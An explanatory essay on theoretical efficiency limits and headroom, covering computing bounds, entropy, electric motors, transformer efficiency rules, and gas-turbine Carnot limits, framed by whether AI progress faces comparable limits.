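# Technologies near their theoretical efficiency limits, and whether AI has comparable limits

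## What a theoretical efficiency limit is

A theoretical limit is a bound on performance that follows from physics or mathematics under stated assumptions, regardless of the current state of engineering. An electric motor cannot deliver more mechanical energy than the electrical energy it takes in. A radio link with a given bandwidth and noise level cannot carry data reliably above a certain rate. Some technologies are already close to their limits, so there is little room left to improve on those measures. Large electric motors convert over 99% of their input into mechanical energy, and the best error-correcting codes, which protect data against noise, need only a few percent more signal power than the theoretical minimum.

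Artificial intelligence has improved quickly for more than a decade, and because it runs on physical machines, it may face a limit of this kind too. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Forethought, 2025) examines how far away such limits might be, since that distance determines how much AI could still improve. Little improvement remains if present systems are already near their limits, but possibly an extreme amount if the limits are very high. The essay adds that progress could slow long before then, through diminishing returns or regulation. The distance to a limit is therefore a measure of the maximum remaining gain, not of how fast that gain will come.

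### Limits of physics and limits of engineering

In everyday use, "limit" can mean either a theoretical limit or one that money, better materials or more knowledge would change. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Seawater desalination bandwidth study 2017* (2017) distinguishes the two by giving four levels of energy use for turning seawater into fresh water. "Current typical" is what American plants used in 2016. "State of the art" is what they would use with the best technology already in use anywhere, and "practical minimum" is what they would use if technologies still under development worked and plants adopted them. The "thermodynamic minimum" is the least energy the separation needs under ideal conditions, which no commercial plant can attain. Only this last level is a theoretical limit, because it is fixed for a given salinity and temperature, while a cheaper membrane or a better pump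 can change the other three.

Practical limits often constrain a technology before theoretical ones do. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models AI systems that help to build their successors, says that power supply, cooling, networking and data centre construction time may hold AI systems back well before fundamental limits on computation become relevant.

Many of the best-known theoretical limits come from four sources. Conservation of energy caps every efficiency ratio (useful output divided by input of the same kind) at 100%. The second law of thermodynamics limits how much work an engine can get from heat and sets the minimum energy needed to desalinate water. Detailed balance, the rule that a body in equilibrium emits light at each wavelength as strongly as it absorbs it, means a solar cell cannot absorb sunlight without radiating some energy back. Information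 theory limits how much a message can be compressed and how fast it can be sent over a noisy channel.

For computing, the standard survey is by the computer scientist Igor Markov. Markov (2014), in *Limits on fundamental limits to computation*, sorted the known limits by subject (manufacturing, design effort, energy and time, space and time, information and complexity) and also by the level at which they arise, a scheme he took from earlier work on chips. Some of his entries:

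| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fundamental | Speed of light; minimum heat for erasing a bit; Shannon's channel capacity |
| Material | Conductivity; bandgap; spacing between atoms |
| Device | Current leakage in a transistor; signal-to-noise ratio |
| Circuit | Delay in the wiring; power density; cooling |
| System and software | Synchronization between parts; cost |

The table lists the limits from hardest to easiest to change. No redesign can change the speed of light, but a different material changes the conductivity, and a different layout changes the wiring delay.

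### Conditional limits

The order is not wholly reliable, though, because chipmakers got past a limit that Markov lists as fundamental. The Abbe diffraction limit describes how small a spot a lens can focus light into. With the best optics of the time, the smallest feature was the wavelength divided by 2.8, or about 69 nanometres for the 193-nanometre lasers that chip factories use to print circuits. Transistors with 65-nanometre features should therefore have been out of reach, but the same lasers went on to serve the 45-nanometre generation of chips and later generations down to 14 nanometres. Engineers shone the light at an angle through the mask, the stencil for the circuit. They also distorted the mask, sometimes until it no longer resembled the circuit, so that the blur produced the shape they wanted.

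Diffraction still sets a minimum size for a focused spot, but that minimum applied to printed features only under a particular way of printing. A conditional limit like this one holds for a given design, material or operating condition, and it moves when that changes. The best-known limit on solar cells is also conditional, because it applies to cells made with a single light-absorbing junction. Markov advises anyone who runs into a limit to examine its assumptions, since they show where there might be a way around it.

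Mathematical limits also hold only under certain conditions. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will halt. Markov remarks that software developers decide this for particular programs when they review each other's code, as do teachers when they grade programming exams. This is consistent with Turing's theorem, which rules out only a method that works for every program.

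### Tight and loose bounds

A bound is tight if real or constructible systems can approach it as closely as desired, and loose if even the best possible system would fall well short of it. The speed of light, for example, is a valid upper bound on how fast a person can run 100 metres, but it is too loose to be useful. A nearly tight bound exists for multiplying large numbers. Any method must take at least as long as it takes to read the digits, and the best-known methods take only slightly longer than that as the numbers grow. For numbers under a thousand bits, however, these methods are slower in practice than simpler ones, so their closeness to the bound matters only for numbers larger than many users ever multiply.

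Markov uses "tight" in a more practical sense, to describe limits that obstruct long-term improvement in something engineers care about, and he found few of them. One came from a 1988 paper by Fisher on parallel computing. Signals travel at a finite speed, so in *t* time steps a processor can receive data only from processors within a distance proportional to *t*. On a flat grid, the number of those processors grows as *t*², and each has done at most *t* steps of work, so the work that can contribute to an answer grows no faster than *t*³. However many processors share it, a calculation that takes *T* steps on one processor therefore needs at least on the order of the cube root of *T* steps on a flat grid, and the fourth root in three dimensions. For a trillion steps, that is roughly 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constant factors. This limit affects real machines, since they spend much of their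 time on communication.

Limits derived from basic physics are mostly much further away. Markov cites two calculations that would allow Moore's law, the periodic doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to continue for another 150 and 600 years. The semiconductor industry's consensus in 2014 was that it would last another 10 to 20, for technological and economic reasons. The two longer figures may be correct as bounds, but they didn't help anyone plan a chip. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) similarly describes the energy limits on intelligent systems, taken as absolute targets, as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware". The ratio these limits apply to, information processed to energy used, is already useful for comparing systems, provided they follow the same conventions about what to count.

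Headroom is the gap between the best achieved value and the limit, expressed as a factor or in percentage points. Large headroom can therefore mean either that engineers still have much to improve or that the bound is loose and the true limit, which nobody has yet worked out, is much closer to what has been achieved.

### Proven ceilings and best-known values

A record that has stood for decades can look like a theoretical limit. A well-known case in computer science was 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The textbook method takes a number of steps proportional to *n*², and researchers came to believe that no method could have an exponent below 2. They held a similar belief about the exponent of 3 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network.

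The reasons for believing the 3SUM conjecture were weak. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, printed a note about them that one of the blog's writers had drafted about two years earlier. Many researchers had tried and failed to beat *n*², which the writer called worth noting but not mathematical evidence. The other reason was personal opinion. The writer regretted that no theorem tied 3SUM to a really large class of hard problems, as one does for the conjecture that P differs from NP. About 15 to 20 problems were known to be equivalent to 3SUM.

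*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) gives methods with exponents of 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP, below the supposed limits of 2 and 3. The methods build on an algorithm discovered by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. The practical gain is tiny, since for a list of a billion numbers the new 3SUM exponent alone would save under 2% of the steps. The best-known exponent shows only what is possible, and ruling out anything better takes a proof. For 3SUM, the obvious proven bound is the time needed to read the list, which is proportional to *n*, so the true minimum lies between *n* and *n*^1.9992. Markov had already warned that most limits of this mathematical kind lacked proofs and rested on experience.

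### Measuring progress near a ceiling

When a technology is close to a proven efficiency limit, its efficiency figure becomes a poor guide to progress. A motor that draws 1,000 kilowatts turns 20 kilowatts into heat at 98% efficiency and 10 kilowatts at 99%, so a gain of one percentage point halves the waste. The next two halvings raise efficiency to 99.5% and then 99.75%. Engineers can keep reducing the waste by the same proportion, but each reduction adds less to the efficiency figure.

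Which figure matters depends on what it is used for. The cooling system can be smaller because it has half as much heat to remove, but the electricity bill falls by about 1%, and even a perfect motor would reduce it by only about 1% more.

A device can be close to its theoretical limit and still waste much of its input if that limit is well below 100%. Suppose physics limits a device to 40% efficiency. Improving it from 36% to 38% halves the distance to the limit but only reduces the waste from 64% of the input to 62%. No improvement to this design can bring the waste below 60% without changing the condition that sets the limit.

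Forecasters have to make an assumption about how fast a technology improves as it nears its limit. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites Markov's list of fundamental limits to justify capping both hardware and software efficiency. It also notes that a fair share of standard algorithms already match a proven lower bound on how their running time grows with input size. In the model, the growth rate shrinks in proportion to the distance left, measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, growth runs at half its unconstrained rate after a thousandfold gain and at a sixth after a hundred-thousandfold gain. The modellers chose this assumption for its flexibility, and users can set the ceilings to match their own beliefs. A technology could just as well improve at full speed until it was nearly at the limit and then stop.

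### Entropy, bits and nats

Limits on communication, on the heat that computing gives off and on the prediction of text all use one further quantity, entropy, which is the average uncertainty of a random outcome. The definition comes from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the work that founded information theory. If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is

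$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Each outcome contributes its surprise, −log *p*, weighted by how often it occurs. Base-2 logarithms give a result in bits, a word Shannon credits to J. W. Tukey. Natural logarithms give a result in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit (0.693 nats). If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the surprise is 0.15 bits for heads and 3.32 bits for tails. Its entropy is the average surprise, 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits (0.33 nats). Entropy is zero only when the outcome is certain, and it is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Additional information, such as the preceding letters in a sentence, can lower the average uncertainty about what comes next but cannot raise it.

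Shannon used entropy to prove a fully tight bound. If a source produces *H* bits per symbol and a noiseless channel carries *C* bits per second, no code can send more than *C*/*H* symbols per second on average, and some codes come arbitrarily close to that rate. For the biased coin and a channel of 1 bit per second, the limit is about 2.13 flips per second. A code that uses one bit per flip sends 1 flip per second. A better code groups the flips in pairs and gives the most common pair, two heads, a one-bit codeword and the other pairs two or three bits. That averages 0.645 bits per flip, or 1.55 flips per second. Groups of three reach 1.88. Longer groups get closer to the limit, but the sender has to wait for more flips before sending anything, and the table of codewords doubles in size with each flip added to the group.

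## Electric motors and power transformers

An electric motor turns electrical energy into motion, and a transformer raises or lowers the voltage of an alternating current. The most efficient large motors and transformers convert more than 99% of their input into useful output, so their efficiency can improve by less than one percentage point. Both lose energy through much the same physical effects, which also explain why the largest machines are the most efficient.

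### Where the energy goes in a motor

In an alternating-current motor, current in a ring of fixed windings produces a rotating magnetic field, which pulls the rotor round. Steel cores inside the windings strengthen and guide the field. In an induction motor, the usual type in industry, the field also drives currents through metal bars in the rotor. A large synchronous motor typically has rotor windings with their own direct-current supply, and its rotor turns exactly in step with the field. Some of the energy turns into heat along the way:

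| Energy loss | Cause | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Winding resistance | Current heats the copper or aluminium | Square of the current, so roughly the square of the load |
| Hysteresis | Each reversal of the steel's magnetization takes some energy | Frequency and field strength; hardly at all on load |
| Eddy currents | The changing field drives small loops of current inside the steel | Squares of frequency, field strength and sheet thickness; hardly at all on load |
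| Friction and air drag | Bearings rub and the rotor stirs the air | Speed (drag takes power at about the cube of speed); hardly at all on load |
| Stray losses | Leaking and uneven fields heat the frame, the windings and the rotor surface | Roughly the square of the load |

At half load, a motor's windings give off only about a quarter of their full-load heat, but its core and bearings waste almost as much energy as at full load. A lightly loaded motor is therefore inefficient, because these nearly constant losses take a large share of its input power.

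Designers can reduce each of these effects. Thicker conductors have less resistance. Adding silicon to the steel makes it a poorer conductor, which weakens the eddy currents. Building the core from thin insulated sheets instead of a solid block also weakens them. According to *IE1 to IE5 Motor Classes Explained*, a guide from the equipment vendor Electrical Trader, casting the rotor's conductors in copper reduces rotor losses by 15–25%, and the steel sheets in efficient motors can be as thin as 0.35 millimetres.

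### Why large machines are more efficient

If an engineer doubles every dimension of a motor but keeps the same materials, rotation speed, magnetic field strength and current per square millimetre of conductor, the conductors and the core each have four times the cross-section. The conductors therefore carry four times the current, and four times as much magnetic flux passes through the core, which makes the voltage four times as high. Power is current times voltage, so it rises sixteenfold. The motor contains only eight times as much metal, and each cubic centimetre gives off as much heat as before, so the heat rises eightfold and the share of input power wasted falls by about half.

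In general, a machine's power grows as the fourth power of its length and its heat as the third, so the share of power it wastes is inversely proportional to the fourth root of its power. A machine with 10,000 times the power wastes about a tenth as large a share. Air drag is an exception, since at a fixed speed it grows roughly 32-fold when the dimensions double. This is one reason very large machines usually turn more slowly. Cooling also gets harder, because doubling the dimensions increases the heat eightfold but the surface area only fourfold.

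Transformers follow the same rule. Their ratings are in kilovolt-amperes (kVA), which equal kilowatts when current and voltage are in step. For one family of air-cooled transformers, the Department of Energy (2024) requires larger units to be more efficient, with minimums of 98.31% at 15 kVA and 99.42% at 1,000 kVA. These allow losses of 1.69% and 0.58%. From the smaller unit's loss, the fourth-root rule predicts 0.59% for the larger one. This match isn't independent evidence for the rule, because the department analysed a few representative units and scaled the results to other sizes.

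### Efficiency classes for ordinary motors

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, grades motors by class. Magnetics Magazine's *The Changing Landscape of Electric Motor Efficiency Standards* describes the main standard, which covers motors from 0.12 to 1,000 kilowatts that run directly from the mains. It defines the classes IE1 to IE4. Manufacturers also sell motors as IE5, a class that aims for about a fifth less energy loss than IE4. For a four-pole 11-kilowatt motor on a 50-hertz supply, the values are:

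| Class | Minimum efficiency | Heat at full output |
|---|---|---|
| IE1 | 87.6% | 1.56 kW |
| IE2 | 89.8% | 1.25 kW |
| IE3 | 91.4% | 1.04 kW |
| IE4 | 93.3% | 0.79 kW |
| IE5 | about 94.6% | 0.63 kW |

Each efficiency class allows about a fifth less heat than the class below it. Process Industry Informer expects an IE6 class to cut the heat by another 20%, which would add about one percentage point to this motor's efficiency, compared with more than two for the step from IE1 to IE2.

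Governments have made some of these classes legal minimums. The European Union has required IE4 for most new motors between 75 and 200 kilowatts since July 2023, and Electrical Trader says similar American requirements for mid-range motors start in June 2027.

### The 99.13% motor

The IEC classes stop at one megawatt, and the most efficient motors are far larger. In 2025 ABB, an electrical engineering company, measured an efficiency of 99.13% in a 56-megawatt synchronous motor that will drive air-separation equipment at a steel plant in India. ABB's previous world record, set in 2017, was 99.05% for a 44-megawatt motor. ABB's *Crafting Excellence* describes another large motor with an efficiency of 98.95%. In June 2026 ABB's *Top Industrial Efficiency* web page still listed 99.13% as the record.

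With the new record, the share of energy wasted fell from 0.95% to 0.87%, a reduction of about 8% in eight years. In *What are the limits to motor efficiency?*, Porsby, who leads research on such motors at ABB, credits better simulation, more precise manufacturing and careful use of proven technology rather than exotic materials. Porsby expects the next 8% reduction, which would bring efficiency to about 99.2%, to be far harder.

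Much of the record efficiency is due to size. An 11-kilowatt IE4 motor wastes 6.7% of its input, and scaling that loss by the fourth-root rule gives about 0.8% at 56 megawatts. The comparison is rough because the two motors are of different types, but it suggests that the giant motor's efficiency comes more from its size than from better motor technology.

The customer's alternative was ABB's standard design, at 98.64%. According to ABB, the better motor will save 61 gigawatt-hours and $5.9 million over 25 years, recovering its extra cost in just over three months. The energy figure optimistically assumes that the motor runs continuously at full power for all 25 years, although air separation plants do run for long periods without stopping. The figures imply an electricity price of about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a saving of $236,000 a year and a price premium of roughly $60,000.

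On the same assumptions, the motor uses about $48 million of electricity a year. About $415,000 of that is lost as waste heat, which is the most any future motor could save this customer. Raising efficiency from 99.05% to 99.13% saves about $39,000 a year. These amounts depend heavily on the price of electricity and the hours of use. The 2017 motor beat its contracted efficiency by 0.25 percentage points, which ABB valued at only about $500,000 over 20 years. If that motor also ran nonstop at full power, ABB's figure implies an electricity price of about 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

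### How a transformer's efficiency depends on its load

A transformer has no moving parts, so it loses no energy to friction or drag. Alternating current in one winding magnetizes a steel core back and forth, and the changing field produces a voltage in a second winding. The ratio of turns in the two windings sets the ratio of their voltages. The transformer loses energy as heat in two ways. The no-load loss occurs in the core and is nearly constant whenever the transformer is connected. The load loss occurs in the windings and is proportional to the square of the current.

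Let *S* be the rated power, *x* the load as a fraction of it, *P*₀ the no-load loss and *P*ₖ the load loss at full load. If current and voltage are in step, the efficiency is

$$\eta(x) = \frac{xS}{xS + P_0 + x^2 P_k}$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by *x* gives *S*/(*S* + *P*₀/*x* + *xP*ₖ), so efficiency is highest where *P*₀/*x* + *xP*ₖ is smallest. Setting the derivative of that sum to zero gives *P*₀ = *x*²*P*ₖ. Efficiency therefore peaks at the load where the core and the windings give off equal heat.

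A 1,000 kVA transformer with a no-load loss of 0.8 kilowatts and a full-load winding loss of 7.2 kilowatts is most efficient at √(0.8/7.2), or one third, of full load. There the core and the windings each waste 0.8 kilowatts, and the efficiency is 333.3/(333.3 + 1.6), or 99.52%. It falls to 99.21% at full load and to 99.14% at a tenth of full load. An efficiency figure is therefore of little use without the load at which it applies, and a buyer who knows the usual load can choose a design whose efficiency peaks near it.

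### Grain-oriented and amorphous steel

The usual core material is grain-oriented electrical steel, which contains a little silicon. Manufacturers roll and heat it so that its crystals line up in the direction in which it magnetizes most easily. The alternative is amorphous metal, made by cooling a molten alloy too quickly for crystals to form. Because it has no crystals, it loses less energy when its magnetization reverses. It is also made in ribbons thinner than the steel sheets, which reduces eddy currents. The Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2024), the text of its current transformer rule, puts the reduction in no-load loss at about 50–70%.

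If an amorphous core reduces the no-load loss in the worked example by 60%, to 0.32 kilowatts, and the winding loss stays the same, the results are:

| Load | Grain-oriented core | Amorphous core | Cut in heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.14% | 99.61% | 55% |
| 33% | 99.52% | 99.67% | 30% |
| 75% | 99.36% | 99.42% | 10% |
| 100% | 99.21% | 99.25% | 6% |

The amorphous core helps most when the transformer is nearly idle. Manufacturers raised this point about data centres, where they said transformers typically run at 65–80% of capacity. Some added that amorphous transformers are less efficient than ordinary ones at high load. The department agreed that heavily loaded transformers gain less, but denied that the material makes them less efficient. Because an amorphous core has a low no-load loss, a manufacturer can use cheaper windings and still pass the efficiency test. The cheapest compliant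 amorphous transformer may therefore waste more energy at high load, though manufacturers can choose better windings.

Amorphous metal also has drawbacks. It saturates (stops gaining magnetization) in a weaker field, so the core needs a larger cross-section. Utilities and manufacturers also complained of brittle cores, loose metal flakes and noise. The department replied that better manufacturing had largely solved these problems, and that more than 90% of the oil-filled distribution transformers sold in Canada have amorphous cores. The larger core adds weight, but at high efficiency an amorphous transformer can be lighter than a grain-oriented one. Data from the manufacturer Eaton on certain designs showed that meeting a proposed stricter standard made a transformer about 1% heavier than an ordinary grain-oriented one if it used amorphous metal, and 50% heavier if it used grain-oriented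 steel.

### The 2024 transformer rule

Distribution transformers make the last reduction in voltage before electricity reaches homes and businesses. As the Appliance Standards Awareness Project, a group that campaigns for efficiency standards, points out, almost all electricity passes through at least one transformer, so small improvements add up. The Department of Energy's April 2024 rule states its requirements as cuts in energy loss:

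| Transformer type | Required cut | Example of new minimum efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid-immersed, single-phase, up to 100 kVA | 5% | 99.15% at 50 kVA |
| Liquid-immersed, single-phase, over 100 kVA | 20% | 99.59% at 500 kVA |
| Liquid-immersed, three-phase, under 500 kVA | 20% | 99.33% at 150 kVA |
| Liquid-immersed, three-phase, 500 kVA and over | 5% | 99.46% at 1,000 kVA |
| Low-voltage dry-type, single-phase | 30% | 98.81% at 50 kVA |
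| Low-voltage dry-type, three-phase | 20% | 99.06% at 150 kVA |
| Medium-voltage dry-type | 20% | 99.35% at 1,000 kVA (three-phase, lowest insulation class) |

Liquid-immersed transformers use oil for cooling, and dry-type ones use air. The rule covers units made in or imported into the United States from April 23, 2029. For the 1,000 kVA liquid-immersed transformer, a 5% cut in losses raises the minimum efficiency only from about 99.43% to 99.46%. Even so, the department expects the standards for liquid-immersed transformers to save 13% of the energy that units bought over 30 years would otherwise use.

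Under the Department of Energy's much stricter first proposal, announced in *DOE Proposes New Efficiency Standards For Distribution Transformers* (2022), almost all new transformers would have had amorphous cores. The proposal came during a shortage. The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* (2026) reports that prices rose roughly 40% after inflation between 2020 and 2024, and that orders were taking about two years by early 2024. In June 2023, 47 senators urged the department not to make the shortage worse. Only one American company, Cleveland-Cliffs, produced grain-oriented steel for these transformers, and only one, Metglas, produced amorphous metal.

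The final rule was a compromise. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported that the proposal would have required about 95% of the steel in distribution transformers to be amorphous, while the final rule lets about 75% remain grain-oriented. Manufacturers also got five years to comply instead of three. The Congressional Research Service says the final standards are not expected to force a switch to amorphous steel. That is true of most of the market, but the department expects manufacturers to use mainly amorphous cores for the liquid-immersed types that face a 20% cut.

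Cleveland-Cliffs initially welcomed the compromise. Steel Market Update (2024) quoted the company on "the danger of relying on amorphous metal", which it described as scarce and dependent on imported materials. Two years later, the company opposed the rule. In April 2026, the president declared transformers and core steel essential to national defence (Federal Register, 2026). In June, the Department of Energy asked for comments on how the 2029 standards affect national security, domestic manufacturing and supply.

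The replies mostly favoured keeping the rule, Utility Dive reported in July. The main manufacturers' association asked the department not to disrupt it. The association of investor-owned utilities wanted more time to comply but opposed repeal, which would strand investments companies had already made. Cleveland-Cliffs asked for changes that would keep grain-oriented steel in use for every type of transformer, and called the efficiency gains negligible. In August 2026, Electrical Contractor's *DOE Reevaluates Biden Era Efficiency Rules for Distribution Transformers* still described a change as under consideration.

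### Why progress stops short of 100%

Conservation of energy limits efficiency to 100% but sets no minimum amount of waste. A transformer designer can keep reducing waste by using more metal. If every dimension doubles while the power stays the same, the current per square millimetre and the magnetic field strength can each fall to a quarter. Each cubic centimetre then gives off about a sixteenth as much heat, and the transformer has eight times the volume, so the total heat falls by half. Raising efficiency from 99.5% to 99.75% this way takes eight times as much metal, and reaching 99.875% takes 64 times as much.

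Eaton told the Department of Energy that a larger core needs thicker conductors, which have higher stray and eddy losses and so require still thicker conductors. The department uses the term "efficiency wall" for the point where a small gain in efficiency brings a steep rise in cost. Changing the material moves the wall, for example from aluminium to copper windings or from grain-oriented to amorphous cores. In this respect the wall resembles a conditional limit, but it depends on costs as well as physics.

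Buyers often choose transformers that are less efficient than current technology allows. Some utilities compare transformers by total owning cost, which is the purchase price plus the value of the electricity a transformer will waste over its life. Metglas, which has a commercial interest in amorphous transformers, said that they made up about 10% of new American installations in 1992 and that their share then fell, largely because fewer utilities bought on that basis. According to the department, most manufacturers also have equipment for cores made of the older, grain-oriented material, and they keep using it even for some sizes where an amorphous transformer would be cheaper to buy.

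The value of further savings also varies widely. The department estimates that the extra cost of meeting the 2024 standards will take from 1.6 to 20.1 years to pay back, depending on the type of transformer, against an average lifetime of 32 years. For the type with the longest payback, the average buyer loses $1,438 over the transformer's life, because savings decades later are worth less than money spent today.

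ABB examined more than 1,000 large motors and generators that its Swedish factory delivered between 2015 and 2025, and found that these customers, too, routinely specified less than the best available efficiency. Its high-efficiency range typically raises a machine's efficiency from about 98.5% to 98.7–98.8%, and ABB estimates that the extra cost pays for itself in six months to three years. ABB sells these machines, so its estimate may be generous, but even a three-year payback is short for a machine that runs for more than 20 years. Efficiency also competes with cost and power density, which designers can keep improving. *Ultra-fast 30,000-rpm motor can make your future EV lighter and cheaper* (Heptinstall, 2026) describes one example.

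## Gas turbines and wind turbines

Gas turbines and wind turbines have lower theoretical efficiency limits than motors and transformers, which could in principle approach 100%. Engineers have raised the limit for gas turbines by building machines that run hotter. The limit for wind turbines is fixed at 59.3% for any open rotor, and manufacturers have increased output mainly by building larger turbines.

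### The Carnot limit

A heat engine takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and releases the rest to something colder, usually the air or a river. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that the temperatures of the hot and cold sides limit the share of the heat that can become work.

The modern derivation uses thermodynamic entropy, which is measured in energy per degree, unlike Shannon's entropy in bits. A body that gives up heat *Q* at absolute temperature *T* loses entropy *Q*/*T*, and a body that absorbs heat gains entropy in the same way. Suppose an engine takes heat *Q*ₕ from a source at *T*ₕ and releases *Q*꜀ at the lower temperature *T*꜀. After each cycle the engine is back in its starting state, so its own entropy has not changed. The second law of thermodynamics forbids total entropy to fall, so the cold side must gain at least as much as the hot side loses,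 and *Q*꜀/*T*꜀ ≥ *Q*ₕ/*T*ₕ. The work is the difference between the two amounts of heat, which gives

$$\eta = \frac{Q_h - Q_c}{Q_h} = 1 - \frac{Q_c}{Q_h} \le 1 - \frac{T_c}{T_h}$$

The engine has to release some heat, but it can release less than it takes in, because a joule of heat adds more entropy to a cold body than it removes from a hot one. The larger the ratio between the two temperatures, the less heat the engine has to release.

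The hot temperature used to calculate a gas turbine's Carnot limit is the firing temperature, the temperature of the gas when it reaches the first row of rotating blades. Gülen (2021), in *Gas Turbines*, estimated it at 1,551–1,571°C for one manufacturer's leading model. At the upper figure (1,844 kelvin), with outside air at 15°C (288 kelvin), the Carnot limit is 1 − 288/1,844, or 84.4%.

### Combined-cycle plants

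In a gas turbine, a compressor squeezes air into a chamber where fuel burns in it. The hot gas then expands through a turbine, which drives both the compressor and a generator. The model that Gülen analysed converts 43.3% of the fuel's energy into electricity, and its exhaust leaves at about 660°C. A combined-cycle plant uses this exhaust to boil water, and the steam drives a second turbine. This raises the rated efficiency to 63.9%, so the steam turbine converts just over a third of the energy that the gas turbine did not.

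Guinness World Records' *Most efficient combined cycle power plant* lists a record of 64.18%, verified in May 2024 at Keadby 2, a plant in England with Siemens Energy turbines. *Efficiency record of combined cycle power plant* (2011) reports an earlier record of 60.75%, set that year by a Siemens plant at Irsching in Bavaria.

The record figures are not fully comparable. The Irsching figure is net, so it excludes the electricity the plant itself uses. GE (2018) announced a record of 63.08% for a Japanese plant on a gross basis, which includes that electricity. A well-sited plant uses about 1.6% of its output, so the net figure would have been about 62.1%. Guinness World Records does not specify whether the Keadby figure is net or gross. The industry also usually measures the energy in natural gas by its lower heating value, which excludes the heat that water vapour in the exhaust would release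 if it condensed. Including that heat would reduce 64.18% to about 58%.

Keadby's record is about 20 percentage points below the 84% Carnot limit, but part of the gap is unavoidable in this type of engine. The Carnot formula assumes that all the heat enters at the highest temperature. In a gas turbine, the air leaves the compressor at around 440°C and the burning fuel heats it from there to the peak, so much of the heat enters at lower temperatures. Turbomachinery Magazine's *Modern Gas Turbine Combined Cycle* (2013) therefore recommends using an effective average temperature in the formula. For the turbine above, this is about 1,190 kelvin, which lowers the limit to about 76%. A plant with 64% efficiency reaches roughly 85% of that limit. Friction, leaks, cooling air and the temperature gaps needed to move heat into the steam account for most of the remaining gap.

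### How hotter turbines raised the limit

The Carnot limit depends on the two operating temperatures. The lower one depends on the weather or the nearest river, and engineers can do little to change it, so they have worked on raising the upper one. The table gives the turbine inlet temperature, measured where the gas leaves the combustor, for an early power-station turbine and for several generations of machines described in *Development of 1650℃ Class Next Generation JAC Gas Turbine* (Takamura, Iijima and colleagues, 2019). The Carnot limits in the table assume outside air at 15°C.

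| Turbine | Inlet temperature | Carnot limit |
|---|---|---|
| Neuchâtel, Switzerland, 1939 | about 540°C | 65% |
| Mitsubishi M701D, 1980s | 1,150°C | 80% |
| Mitsubishi M501F | 1,350°C | 82% |
| Mitsubishi M501G | 1,500°C | 84% |
| Mitsubishi M501J, tested from 2011 | 1,600°C | 84.6% |
| Mitsubishi M501JAC | 1,650°C | 85.0% |

The gas in the newest turbines is hotter than the melting point of the nickel alloys in their blades. The blades survive because cooling air flows through their hollow interiors and a ceramic coating slows the flow of heat into the metal. Manufacturers also cast some blades as single crystals, which are stronger at high temperatures.

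Air cooling lowers efficiency because the compressor uses energy to compress the air, which then mixes with the hot gas and cools it. In 2013, according to Turbomachinery Magazine, the gas in air-cooled machines typically lost about 110°C between the combustor and the first rotating blades. A design that used steam in closed channels reduced this loss to about 45°C. Better cooling and coatings can therefore raise efficiency even at the same inlet temperature.

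The last 50°C increase in the table raised the Carnot limit by only 0.4 percentage points, yet the plant's rated efficiency rose from 62% to 64%. Takamura and colleagues attribute the improvement to several changes made together, including a thicker coating, a higher compression ratio and a combustor cooled by air instead of steam.

Forecasts of a practical efficiency ceiling have been less reliable than the Carnot limit. Gülen's *Combined Cycle Trends* (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2015) extrapolated past ratings to about 62% in 2025 and 62.5% in 2035, with a margin of one percentage point. Gülen's *How realistic are combined cycle efficiency targets?*, published the same year, put the apparent upper limit at 63% net. By 2021 manufacturers were advertising plants at just over 64%, and Gülen described 65% as close.

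These ratings are for new plants running steadily at full power. In normal service, starts, part-load running and wear reduce efficiency, and Gülen put the best American plants at around 57%.

Raising efficiency through higher temperatures alone is getting harder. Hotter flames produce more nitrogen oxides, which regulators restrict, and hotter exhaust is of little use if the steam pipes cannot withstand more than about 600°C. Gülen considers 70% efficiency out of reach without a different cycle. The leading candidate would burn the fuel in a fixed volume, probably by detonation, so that combustion itself raises the pressure.

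A fuel cell is not subject to the Carnot limit on heat engines because it turns chemical energy directly into electricity, although it has a thermodynamic limit of its own. *Reverion power plant achieves world record efficiency* (2025) describes a container-sized fuel-cell plant in Germany that ran on biogas at 74.2% efficiency. The article presents this as a record for thermal power plants, but fuel cells and heat engines have different limits, and Keadby 2 is far larger, at around 850 megawatts.

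### Efficiency at maximum power

An engine can reach the Carnot limit only by running infinitely slowly. Heat flows at a useful rate only across a temperature difference, and that flow creates entropy. An engine's power therefore falls towards zero as its efficiency approaches the limit.

A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose that heat flows into an otherwise perfect engine at a rate *K*(*T*ₕ − *T*), where *T* is the temperature of the fluid inside and *K* measures how easily heat gets in. The engine's efficiency is then 1 − *T*꜀/*T*, and its power is

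$$P = K(T_h - T)\left(1 - \frac{T_c}{T}\right)$$

If *T* is close to *T*ₕ, the engine is efficient but receives hardly any heat. If *T* is close to *T*꜀, plenty of heat flows in but little of it becomes work. Power is highest in between, at *T* = √(*T*ₕ*T*꜀), where the efficiency is

$$\eta = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{T_c}{T_h}}$$

Curzon and Ahlborn obtained this formula in *Efficiency of a Carnot engine at maximum power output* (1975) for an engine with resistance to heat flow on both the hot and cold sides. Others had found it in the 1950s while studying nuclear power stations. According to Ahlborn and Curzon's *Maximum Power Efficiency* (2025), two journals rejected the 1975 paper, and a referee at the third doubted that the result was relevant.

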